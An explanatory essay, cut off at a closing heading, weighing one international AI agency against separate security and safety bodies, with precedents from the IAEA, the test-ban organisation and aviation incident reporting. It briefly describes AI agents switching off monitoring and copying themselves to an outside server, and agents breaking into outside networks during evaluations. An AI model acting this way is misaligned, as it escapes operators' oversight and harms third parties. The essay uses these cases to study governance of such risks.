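# One international AI agency or separate bodies for security and safety

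## What are the two missions, and what would it mean to combine them?

International agencies are permanent organisations through which governments handle a shared problem. States create them by treaty, pay for them and sit on their governing boards, and a professional staff does the daily work. Nuclear energy, public health, civil aviation and chemical weapons each have one. Since 2023, company executives and political leaders have proposed an agency for artificial intelligence, usually modelled on the nuclear one.

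Supporters of an international AI agency want it to serve two purposes. One is to detect and stop states, groups or firms that build or use AI in ways an agreement forbids. The other is to help everyone who builds AI to prevent accidents and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. One organisation may not be able to do both, because a body that looks for offenders may have trouble getting honest accounts of mistakes.

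### Security, safety and promotion

An agency with a security mission treats the party it watches as a possible offender. Suppose a treaty caps the size of AI training runs, and a government trains a larger model in a data centre it never declared. To catch this, the agency needs declarations it can check, access to sites it chooses, and evidence strong enough to be convincing even if the government denies the violation. If the agency finds a violation, the next step is attribution, an official finding that a named party was responsible for a forbidden act. Other states may then impose sanctions or cut off the supply of chips. The security mission also includes nonproliferation, the effort to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to those barred from having it.

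The safety mission, by contrast, depends on operators' own accounts of what went wrong, near misses included. Suppose a developer finds that its AI agent switched off a monitoring program during a test and copied itself to an outside server, and that staff caught it within the hour. Perhaps nobody outside the company knows. Other developers with similar agents would want to know, but the only people who can tell them have a reason to keep quiet. A safety body typically uses tools such as peer review rather than surveillance. In a peer review, foreign colleagues examine an operator's practice, usually by invitation and without penalties. If they find a problem, the operator fixes it, other operators get a warning, and the body may revise a standard or send help.

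A third mission, promotion, is to spread a technology's benefits through access, training and aid. Proposals for AI bodies tend to include it, even though the debate is about security and safety, because many governments worry more about missing out on the technology than about misusing it. For example, a health ministry in a country with little computing power might ask for money and engineers to adapt a diagnostic model to the local language. The agency would need to know what the ministry lacks and, later, where the equipment went. If it found problems, it would redesign the project or end the funding.

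A single event can concern both security and safety. Suppose the agent in the test breaks into the network of a company abroad. The developer regards this as an accident, but the victim's government cannot tell from outside whether it was deliberate and will want the logs to find out. The safety engineers want the same logs. Similarly, if a test measures whether a model can help design a pathogen, a safety reviewer can use the results to decide which precautions the developer needs, and an inspector can use them to determine whether the developer has crossed a forbidden line. The missions differ in what people do with the information and in what the party that supplied it has to fear, so dividing the work by subject matter will not separate them.

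### Four existing organisations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had 176 member states in 2023 according to TRT World, promotes safe and peaceful uses of nuclear technology and watches for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It can inspect nuclear material under safeguards, the system of accounting and inspections used to verify that states don't divert the material to weapons. It can also report a state to the UN Security Council, but its safety standards are mostly advisory.

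The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the response to disease, and most states belong to it. It can declare an international health emergency and recommend measures, but its experts enter a country only with the government's consent.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets civil aviation standards for its 193 member states. It audits how well governments supervise their airlines and airports, but it cannot ground aircraft or issue fines.

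The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that its 193 member states comply with the treaty banning these weapons. Its inspectors visit declared military and industrial sites, and any member can request a short-notice inspection on another member's territory.

### Four designs for AI

Choosing between one agency and two involves several decisions: whether states sign one treaty or two, whether each mission has its own director, whether the same people do both jobs, and who may read which files. Access to files may matter more than the number of organisations, because two organisations that share a database are in one respect more closely joined than two departments that can't read each other's files. Four designs cover the range from most joined to most separate.

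- One agency with one chain of command. There is one treaty, one board and one director, who can send the same team to inspect a suspect data centre in March and to review a laboratory's containment practice in April. Whatever the team learns on either visit is the agency's to use.
- One agency with firewalled departments. The treaty and the director are still common to both missions, but each department has its own staff, and between them stands a firewall: a rule or structure that stops one mission from using information that somebody gave for the other. The director sits above the wall, so the rule has to settle what the director may see.
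- Two agencies sharing a technical service. Each agency has its own head and decides its own cases. Both send their technical work to one laboratory, which tests models and measures computing power and returns results without judging anybody. People who can do this work are scarce, which is the reason to share them.
- Two agencies with separate treaties and staff. A state can join the safety agency and refuse the security one. Each agency hires its own testers, and a developer may have to satisfy both.

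If the developer with the escaped agent reports it, what happens next depends on how the two missions are organised. Under one chain of command, the official who reads the report can open an investigation the next morning. With firewalled departments, the report stays with the safety staff unless the rules or the director let it through, and the developer has to trust an arrangement it cannot see from outside. Where two agencies share a technical service, the investigators may never see the report, but they could notice that the service's laboratory has been working on that company's model. With separate treaties and staff, they would have to find the incident themselves or hear of it from a government. Each successive design gives the developer more protection but makes it more likely that investigators will miss something the safety engineers already know. Scholars who favour centralisation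 cite this risk, among other arguments.

### What the proposals ask for

The nuclear comparison reached a wide public through OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a post that Quartz dated to 22 May 2023. In it, the company's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA". Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. As Quartz described the plan, the agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. The post uses the language of safety, but these powers belong to the security mission, since a developer that fails a test faces restrictions and the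 passage offers no help. The plan also leaves out promotion, so it in effect adopts only the IAEA's inspection role.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea a month later. According to TRT World, he told reporters that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today", but that only member states could create one. He did not say which of the IAEA's several jobs he had in mind. The plan he endorsed in 2024 was much smaller. His advisory body on AI had recommended, among other things, an exchange for technical standards, a global data framework and "a small AI Office" at the UN to help with them, and Guterres told the United Nations that he fully supported the recommendations. Such an office would serve safety and promotion but would not carry out inspections. The advisory body's report also helped bring about the UN's scientific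 panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026).

Verification returned to the agenda on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal in New York. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission. They want independent evaluation and mandatory pre-deployment testing from companies. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that all regions have access to expertise. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when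 capability thresholds are crossed".

The statement includes all three missions, but it assigns incident reports to governments and verification to the new institution. This split is more likely an accident of drafting than a deliberate division of labour. The leaders do not specify whether the body that verifies would also receive the incident reports, what it would verify (a ceiling on capability, or merely that a company follows its own safety protocol), or what happens to a party that fails. The word "enable" is also vaguer than "carry out", and leaves room for national institutes to do the checking. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the statement creates no agency and defines no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

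In interviews, the two initiators discussed where the institution should sit but said little about how it should work internally. Støre likened it to the IAEA, according to Anews. Stubb told Politico that he preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it carried the UN's name. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 would take up the matter because he saw their approach as more concentrated. The source for both remarks is a Romanian report, DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Guterres endorsed the proposed institution within a day, in the same words as the appeal, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) shows. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General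 to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

France had meanwhile started its own text, the Paris Call, which came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron convened in November. Its signatories also include AI companies, which agreed with governments on a common framework for evaluating advanced models. The framework covers both malicious uses (cyberattacks, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks) and loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so one set of tests would provide evidence for both missions. The signatories also promised stronger early warning and notification of serious incidents, and will study "a specific mechanism" for international cooperation, which the newspaper didn't describe further. It is unclear from the reports which mission the mechanism would serve, since the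 Spanish *seguridad* means both safety and security, although dpa-AFX translated the title as the Paris Call for AI Security. dpa-AFX also reported that Macron later argued for making market access conditional on agreement to the call's principles. That condition would attach a penalty to a cooperative safety pledge, which would then begin to work like an instrument of the security mission.

The most recent proposal dates from 23 November 2026. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for AI risk management "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). His closing statement asked them only to begin discussions. Most of the proposal belongs to the safety mission. In his opening speech, Guterres spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology and shared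 lessons from serious incidents, and said he was not proposing a one-size-fits-all model (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). Promotion is also a large part, with 27 centres of excellence already in a UN-supported network and a proposed fund for which the hosts hope to raise about three billion dollars at first. A count cited by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, shows the need, with 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, as Head Topics reported.

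The security mission is harder to find in the Bridgetown plan. The summit left military uses of AI off its agenda, and Gill described the framework as a structure within which countries could build their own safety arrangements, not a treaty or a regulation. The one element with some force is independent evaluation and oversight of frontier models, which UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* listed among the components. Guterres did not specify who would do the overseeing or to whom they would report. Any of the four designs would fit, as would a loose network of national institutes with no agency. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* called the outcome a political appeal without firm funding and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

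The American position is the largest obstacle to any of this. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to put AI under centralised control or global governance. A year later President Donald Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", as Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reported. Yet the US Treasury secretary attended Macron's meeting, the UN expected a senior American diplomat at Bridgetown, and the administration has agreed with China on a direct channel for AI incidents. The United States seems to object more to supervision than to talks. If so, it might conceivably join a safety body that only exchanges information, but would almost certainly refuse one whose director also commands inspectors.

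## What would a single agency gain?

If a director who commands inspectors would keep the United States out of a safety body, a single agency would have to offer substantial benefits to make up for that. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) lists possible benefits and drawbacks, drawing on the history of trade, climate, labour and other fields. Its question is wider than whether security and safety belong together. It defines centralisation as putting a set of AI issues under a single global institution, and two worldwide agencies would also be fairly centralised by that standard. An argument for strong global institutions therefore doesn't by itself favour one agency over two.

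### Power and membership

A central institution can influence states and rival organisations more than several small ones can. Cihon and colleagues' main example is the World Trade Organization (WTO). Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no central institution, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. States took nearly three decades to amend the protocol to address this.

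A single agency could avoid contradictory responses to the same AI problem. Suppose testers discover a cheap way to remove the safeguards from a popular model. A safety agency would want to warn every developer with a similar model, while a security agency would want as few people as possible to know. The director of a single agency could weigh both concerns and decide, whereas two agencies might each act before hearing from the other.

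But a more powerful agency tends to attract fewer members. Cihon and colleagues expect a central AI body to have trouble getting both wide membership and strict rules. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement, for example, left out most legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, though the United States later withdrew. In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international AI panel, which would have had much less power than an inspectorate. The United States still vetoed it at the G7, and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

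This problem is worse for an agency with both missions. Every additional developer that reports its mistakes helps prevent accidents, so the safety mission benefits from having as many members as possible. The security mission needs strict rules, above all for the few states able to build the most dangerous systems. If one treaty covers both missions, a government has to accept inspections to receive incident reports, whereas two treaties would let it sign up for the reports alone. Supporters of a single agency can answer that combining the missions also attracts members, because a state may accept inspectors to get the benefits, an exchange that is central to the IAEA. That answer works only if the benefits are worth a lot to the states whose membership matters most, and the countries that lead in AI need little help from anyone.

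### Cost and speed

One organisation should also be cheaper than two. Governments belong to hundreds of environmental agreements, many of which overlap, and have to attend separate meetings, report to separate bodies and pay for secretariats that repeat each other's work. Small states and civil-society groups find it hardest to keep up. Cihon and colleagues saw the same duplication starting in AI, with simultaneous meetings around the world. A ministry with only three officials who understand AI would clearly be better off with one annual conference than two.

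Still, most of this saving comes from having a few institutions instead of hundreds. Going from two to one would save little more, and two agencies in the same city could hold their conferences in the same week.

Separate bodies could be set up faster than a single agency. Nineteen countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree on a tariff cut of 26 per cent. In the Uruguay round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues add that talks on a new technology go especially slowly when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments. Both are true of AI. Guterres's one-year deadline for a risk-management framework looks ambitious even without inspections. A combined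 treaty could not be concluded until its hardest chapter was agreed, so developers would have to wait for a deal on inspecting data centres before they could exchange incident reports through the new agency.

One way round this is to found the agency with only the safety mission and add inspectors later. Cihon and colleagues mention such modular expansion, periodic renegotiation and clauses that make rules expire as ways to keep a central body adaptable. The drawback here is that a developer reporting an accident in the agency's second year would know that inspectors might join in its fifth and ask for the old files.

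A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists have only one body to influence, and critics accused the WHO of giving in to undue corporate influence during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. (Several bodies are not much safer in this respect, because rich companies, unlike small charities, can send people to every meeting.) A greater worry is that if a flagship AI agency failed in public, governments might lose confidence in later and better proposals. Separate institutions would all have to fail at once to do the same damage. An agency that survived without achieving anything might be even worse, because it would block a replacement.

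### Choosing between forums

When several institutions cover the same field, governments can choose the one that suits them. This practice, known as forum shopping, works mostly for powerful states. Developed countries, for example, moved the issue of intellectual property in trade from a UN body sympathetic to poorer states to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. With two AI agencies, a state suspected of hiding a training run could say it was already discussing the matter with the safety agency and ask the inspectors to wait. A single chain of command would leave less room for this tactic.

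However, the same freedom can help when a negotiation stalls. Campaigners and sympathetic governments gave up on slow talks about landmines in one UN forum and started their own, which produced the Ottawa Treaty banning the mines. If great-power rivalry paralysed a combined AI agency, there would be no second venue for the less controversial work.

Separate organisations can also sometimes coordinate without a central authority. Several international bodies have worked to cut greenhouse gases within their own fields, often at the request of the UN climate conference. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and a collection of smaller trade treaties merged into the WTO, though this took decades. Cihon and colleagues were unsure whether AI bodies would organise themselves in this way or conflict with one another.

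They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they advised governments to monitor whether existing institutions contradicted one another, worked together and filled the gaps. They also warned that the real obstacle might be rivalry between states, which a new structure would not remove. Much depends on whether the issues are coherent. Trade rules fit together because they govern the same transactions, but it is much less obvious that hunting for violations fits with collecting honest accounts of accidents.

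### Eight functions, four institutions

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues first identified eight functions for international institutions, then sorted them into four possible institutions because the functions in each group support one another and existing organisations offer precedents. The team included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The table's last column applies the distinction between missions, which Ho and colleagues did not use.

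| Institution | Functions | Precedents | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate science panel | Mainly safety |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards; help states apply them; monitor compliance; control inputs such as chips and models | ICAO, the IAEA, the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering | Safety and security |
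| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop frontier AI; spread access to it | The vaccine alliance Gavi | Promotion |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct or support safety research | The physics laboratory CERN, the fusion project ITER | Safety |

The governance organisation would thus combine parts of both missions, for practical reasons. Common standards save national regulators from each working out their own, assistance helps weaker states meet them, and monitoring is useful where states have an incentive to undercut each other. Ho and colleagues treated monitoring as a possibility, however, and described forms ranging from mild to intrusive. In the mildest, governments report on themselves. Organisations such as ICAO, in the middle of the range, check whether a state has adopted good rules and enforces them. The most intrusive form would involve finding and inspecting large data centres.

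The missions fit together well in the middle of this range. If an auditor finds that a national regulator has no one qualified to read a test report, the agency can train someone. Data-centre inspections fit less well with assistance, because states may fear that inspectors will pass secrets to their adversaries. Ho and colleagues also expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. Their reasons therefore support combining assistance with audits of governments much more than with a search for hidden training runs.

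Ho and colleagues proposed a separate body for safety research, the AI Safety Project, because such research has different needs. The project would bring leading scientists together with large computing resources, and it could begin with a few willing governments, companies and civil-society groups. It would obtain models through agreements with developers, who might hesitate because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone would need to run the model) or learn how to build a similar one. To reduce this risk, they suggested restricting membership and dividing up information.

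Researchers would presumably find it even harder to get that access if their own agency could restrict the developer's products. A project that depends on voluntary access is therefore a poor candidate for a merger with an inspectorate. Ho and colleagues did not make this argument. They considered merging the research project with the scientific commission or with the body that spreads access to AI, but did not discuss merging it with monitoring, and they did not claim that their grouping was the most promising.

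### One test, two uses

The best argument for a single agency is specific to AI. The same people research misuse and accidents, on the same computers and often in the same experiment. Ho and colleagues include both in their definition of safety research, which covers studying what a model can do, how reliable it is, and how to make it safer in both respects.

In a test of hacking ability, testers tell a model to break into one of the machines on a practice network. Its success rate indicates how much the model would help a criminal, and the log of its actions shows whether it stayed inside the network. Models sometimes leave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during such an evaluation. A security agency would mainly want the success rate, and a safety agency would mainly want the log. But a model that can break into well-defended systems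 and also tends to act outside its task is a far more serious problem than a model with only one of these traits, and two agencies that each had half the results might not notice it.

Separate agencies would also compete for staff. In 2023, Ho and colleagues described safety talent as very scarce. Cihon and colleagues had already pointed out that fragmented organisations must each pay for machine-learning experts, who are in high demand. Two laboratories would each need a team able to run the hacking test, and the developer would have to prepare its model for both.

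How much the missions overlap depends on what the treaty forbids. If it bans certain capabilities, inspectors have to test models and need the same skills as safety researchers. If it caps the size of training runs, inspectors mostly need to know about chips, electricity and data centres. Ho and colleagues thought that the enormous computing needs of advanced AI might make large projects easier to track, and that automated monitoring might allow inspectors to check a training run closely without learning its secrets. A specialist in why models disobey instructions would be little help with that work. Safety researchers also don't always need the access an inspector needs. They can design many tests through a developer's ordinary online interface. Studies of a model's inner workings require the weights, but not necessarily those of the newest model.

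Two agencies with separate directors could share a technical service, which would avoid most of the duplication in staff and computers. Combining their results would be harder, because someone would need access to both agencies' findings, and each person with that access gives the developer another reason to be careful about what it hands over. The case for one agency therefore depends more on combining evidence quickly than on saving money.

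### Many institutions instead of one

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues instead for a regime complex. In a regime complex, several institutions with overlapping members and tasks cover one field, and none is in charge of the rest. Climate policy already works like this, through treaties, scientific panels, development banks and coalitions of cities.

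The Carnegie Endowment gave three reasons why separate bodies would suit AI. Governments have to work on several tasks at once, from understanding the science to regulating military uses, and dividing these tasks is more practical than overloading one body. Governments can also choose different members for different tasks, so that a worldwide organisation handles some questions and a small group of capable states handles others. Finally, they can start with declarations and informal cooperation while a treaty is still out of reach.

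The second and third reasons are the most relevant to security and safety. On those grounds, the United States and China could exchange incident reports without first agreeing on who may inspect whom. The first reason is less helpful, because work can be divided in many ways. Carnegie divides it into four functions: scientific understanding, standards, shared benefits and collective security. The fourth includes deterring destabilising uses by states and other groups and preparing for existential risks from artificial general intelligence. One institution could therefore handle both hostile use and loss of control, even in a system with no central body.

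Carnegie also acknowledged that, because nobody directs a regime complex as a whole, its institutions may repeat each other's work or leave gaps, and dissatisfied states can seek a friendlier forum or create a competing one. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning, since quarrels among the major powers have left its governance extremely fragmented. If a model is both capable and unreliable, such a gap might mean that each institution assumes another has read the log.

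### Why the test-ban treaty got its own organisation

Supporters of a single AI agency make much the same case that the IAEA made in the 1990s, when governments faced a similar choice. The diplomats who negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva between 1994 and 1996 had to decide who would verify its ban on all nuclear explosions. The IAEA was the obvious candidate. *The IAEA's Role in Nuclear Arms Control* (Timerbaev and Welsh, 1994) recounts that Sweden had already submitted draft treaties in 1993 that gave it the job. In February 1994 the agency told the negotiators that the work fitted its statute and that it had broad technical and administrative experience. It said that it could build the new capabilities with additional resources, and that its existing infrastructure could reduce the cost and time of starting up.

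The following month, Australia proposed a small separate organisation next door to the IAEA. *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report by the British disarmament group Acronym, states that Sweden, Egypt and Brazil led the campaign for the IAEA, the United States and China strongly opposed it, and most states saw merits and drawbacks in both options. The negotiators heard the IAEA's case four times and then chose a separate organisation. It would have its own legal status and budget but be based in Vienna with the IAEA and share some facilities.

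Acronym did not explain why Washington and Beijing objected, but the organisation's design suggests two possible reasons. One is that its work was less like the IAEA's than it sounded. IAEA inspectors mainly account for nuclear material at declared sites. To detect a secret test, the new organisation needed a worldwide network of instruments that pick up seismic waves, airborne radioactivity, underwater sound and shockwaves, along with a data centre to interpret the signals. According to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), the negotiators dismissed routine inspections as unnecessary and provided only for inspections on request. Johnson had followed the talks in Geneva for Acronym.

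The other possible reason is that the five recognised nuclear powers wanted more control. They submit only part of their nuclear activities to the IAEA, under voluntary agreements, but the test ban would bind them like every other state. They wanted permanent seats on any council that might judge them, and a new organisation let them bargain over its rules from the start. Johnson reported that they obtained a formula that in practice assured them of continuous seats. China wanted to require a two-thirds majority before any inspection, while the United States held out for a simple majority. They settled on 30 votes out of 51. If the IAEA had taken over the treaty, the same states would have had to work through its existing board or reopen the rules that governed the rest of its work.

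Separation meant they had to pay for a second conference, council and secretariat. To limit the expense, the treaty requires the organisation to seek to use existing expertise and facilities through arrangements with bodies such as the IAEA. This arrangement has separate treaties and management but some shared resources, which places it between two of the designs for AI.

The new organisation also faced a long delay, but this would have happened whichever agency had the job, because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them had not done so by the end of 2008. In the meantime, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission, which has done much of the technical work and was still in place in November 2024, according to *Navigating the CTBTO* (Mayhew and Höfter, 2024). Its then head, Tibor Tóth, wrote in Johnson's book that 20 monitoring stations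 detected North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, when the network was only 60 per cent complete.

Having two organisations may also have spared the IAEA a quarrel over India. India refused to sign the test ban, objected to pressure to join and withdrew its monitoring stations from the planned network, but remained a member of the IAEA. If the IAEA had administered the ban, its board might have had to argue about India's refusal as well as safeguards and technical aid.

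## Why might suspicion spoil cooperation, and when might it not?

A single agency could combine evidence quickly, but only if people kept supplying it. Reporting an accident to an agency that also looks for offenders is risky, but hiding it is risky too, because someone may find out. Whether suspicion reduces reporting depends on which risk is larger.

### A model of the decision to report

A small model makes the comparison clearer. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose a developer has had a safety incident that no outsider knows about. If it reports the incident, it receives help worth *b*, perhaps a fix that another developer has already worked out. There is also a chance *q* that the report reaches the enforcers, which would cost the developer *L* in fines, sanctions or lost business. On average, reporting is therefore worth *b* − *qL*. If the developer conceals the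 incident, there is a chance *d* that someone discovers it, at a cost of *P*, so concealment costs *dP* on average. Reporting is the better choice if

*b* + *dP* > *qL*

In the simplest version of the case against a combined agency, concealed incidents are never discovered (*d* = 0). Some developers need help more than others, so let *b* range evenly from 0 to 50, and let *L* be 100. If 30 per cent of reports reach the enforcers, a developer that reports loses 30 on average, so only the 40 per cent that value the help at more than 30 will report. If 5 per cent of reports reach the enforcers, the average loss falls to 5, and 90 per cent report.

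If the enforcers also discover one in five concealed incidents and impose a loss of 100 each time, a developer that conceals an incident loses 20 on average. The share of developers that report then rises from 40 to 80 per cent, even if 30 per cent of reports still reach the enforcers. Enforcement can therefore discourage or encourage reporting. The table gives these results and a few others, with *L* and *P* both set to 100.

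| Chance that a report reaches enforcers (*q*) | Chance that a concealed incident is found (*d*) | Share of developers that report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 100% |

If merging two agencies raises *q* from 0.05 to 0.3, the merger would also have to raise *d* from zero to 0.25 to keep 90 per cent of developers reporting. That is a large increase, and inspectors can search for hidden incidents without access to the safety files. The last row shows a better arrangement, in which inspectors are effective but rarely see a report.

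In the model, however, a developer that reports an incident no longer risks the penalty *P*. If inspectors can discover the incident independently and impose the penalty anyway, the condition for reporting becomes *b* > *qL*. Inspectors then encourage reporting only if they treat developers that report more leniently than those that don't. If the safety body is separate, the two agencies have to agree on this leniency in advance.

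### Rewards for confessing

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, the economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994) studied a purer case, in which offenders report themselves straight to the enforcers. They identified two advantages. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect offenders who confess, and those offenders face a definite penalty instead of an uncertain one.

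In the example above, a developer that conceals an incident loses 20 on average, so an agency could offer to settle every reported incident for a fixed 19. The enforcers would read every report (*q* = 1), but *L* would be only 19, so even a developer with no use for the help would report. So an enforcer can receive the reports, provided that the penalty is small and predictable and the risk of discovery is real.

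An international agency would struggle to meet these conditions. It can promise that its own staff will be lenient, but not that a government reading its findings won't cut off the supply of chips. Other states may also refuse to accept a small fixed penalty for a forbidden training run. And a confession may not contain what safety engineers need, because a party that reports to reduce its penalty has a reason to admit that something happened but little reason to explain at length why. William Reynard, who directed the US reporting system for aviation incidents, made a similar point in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. He wrote that compulsory systems may bring in more reports, but that these may be superficial because the people who file them have doubts about how the authorities will use them.

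### What the model leaves out

The model includes only a report's benefit to the party that files it. Most of the benefit may go to others, who can use the report to avoid the same accident. Developers will therefore report less than would be best for everyone, even without an enforcer.

It also treats each report as a single transaction, although agencies and developers deal with each other for years. An agency that punishes one honest reporter will lose reports from everyone who hears about it, so agencies have a reason to keep their promises. But developers can also remember a broken promise after the officials who broke it have left. Developers decide whether to report based on the *q* they believe in, which may be much higher than the true figure.

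The model also omits false accusations. If a detailed report makes a foreign government more likely to mistake an accident for an attack, an innocent developer can have as much to lose as a guilty one. Finally, the model takes the number of incidents as given. If reporting earns forgiveness, some developers may take less care, and a rise in reports could partly reflect a rise in accidents.

### Inspectors have secrets to keep too

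The security mission also relies on volunteered information. A government may learn from a spy or a satellite that another state is violating a treaty, and want an international agency to act without revealing how the government knows. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argued that fear of exposing sources and methods deters states from sharing such intelligence, and that an organisation equipped to protect secrets can reduce this fear. They examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that as the IAEA became better at shielding intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Such cases are few, so the fall could have had other causes. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, likewise concluded that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the agencies that give it and the bodies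 that receive it, but that verification ultimately depends on it.

An agency with a reputation for discretion might therefore do well at both missions. But governments pass on tips because they want inspectors to act, while developers report accidents on the understanding that inspectors won't. Protecting a government's secrets can also weaken developers' trust. Suppose a developer reports an accident in March, and inspectors arrive in April. Perhaps a foreign intelligence service noticed the same event, but the agency cannot prove this without exposing its source. The developer, and every other developer that hears the story, may conclude that the report leaked. A separate safety body could fall under the same suspicion, though with less reason.

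Enforcers may also want to keep some violations quiet. Carnegie and Carson argued in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can undermine the rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. Enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively. For a party with an accident to report, this discretion could reduce the expected loss but also makes it harder to predict.

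### Work that is easy to count

Even an agency that keeps its secrets might gradually neglect safety. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when one person has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer offers strong rewards for the measurable results, the person puts less effort into the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. To prevent this, the employer can weaken the rewards or assign the easily measured tasks and the others to separate jobs.

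In a combined AI agency, the governing board could count inspections and violations, but not accidents that never happened. Reynard, who had to justify the aviation system's budget, conceded that "it is impossible to document a non-event". A director under pressure to show results might move staff from safety to inspections without deciding that safety mattered less. Holmström and Milgrom's solution would then be to separate the missions.

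Still, security may not always be the easier mission to measure. Inspectors who find nothing may have missed something, and safety staff can count workshops and peer reviews. Whether an agency drifts toward one mission depends on what the governments funding it reward. If the same governments fund two agencies, the drift could reappear in how they divide money between them.

### How pilots came to report to NASA

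American aviation tested several of these ideas within about ten years. On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The United crew told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting.

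The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes American aviation rules and punishes people who break them, opened an incident-reporting scheme in the spring of 1975. Under the generous terms of its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operations, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. On written request, the FAA would also keep names secret as far as the law allowed. The form had a box for requesting anonymity alongside spaces for the reporter's name and signature, and it was addressed to FAA headquarters.

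Pilots and air traffic controllers were suspicious of the new scheme, and most aviation organisations opposed it. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a legal history of the scheme, Eisenbraun (1980) traced some of the distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied data for that study believed the agency had manipulated or omitted what they sent. A pilots' magazine later explained that citizens were reluctant to work with "the cops who might punish them in reward for their cooperation".

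The FAA therefore asked NASA, which studied human error in aviation but could not discipline anyone, to collect the reports. In its 1976 circular, the FAA explained that using a third party would further protect reporters' anonymity and increase the flow of information. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. NASA's analysts telephoned reporters if they needed more detail, then removed the names, aiming to do so within 72 hours. They returned the identifying part of the form to the reporter as a receipt.

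The main difference was who received the reports. The immunity hardly changed. It still covered everyone involved, required a prompt report and had the same exceptions.

### Did the change of recipient matter?

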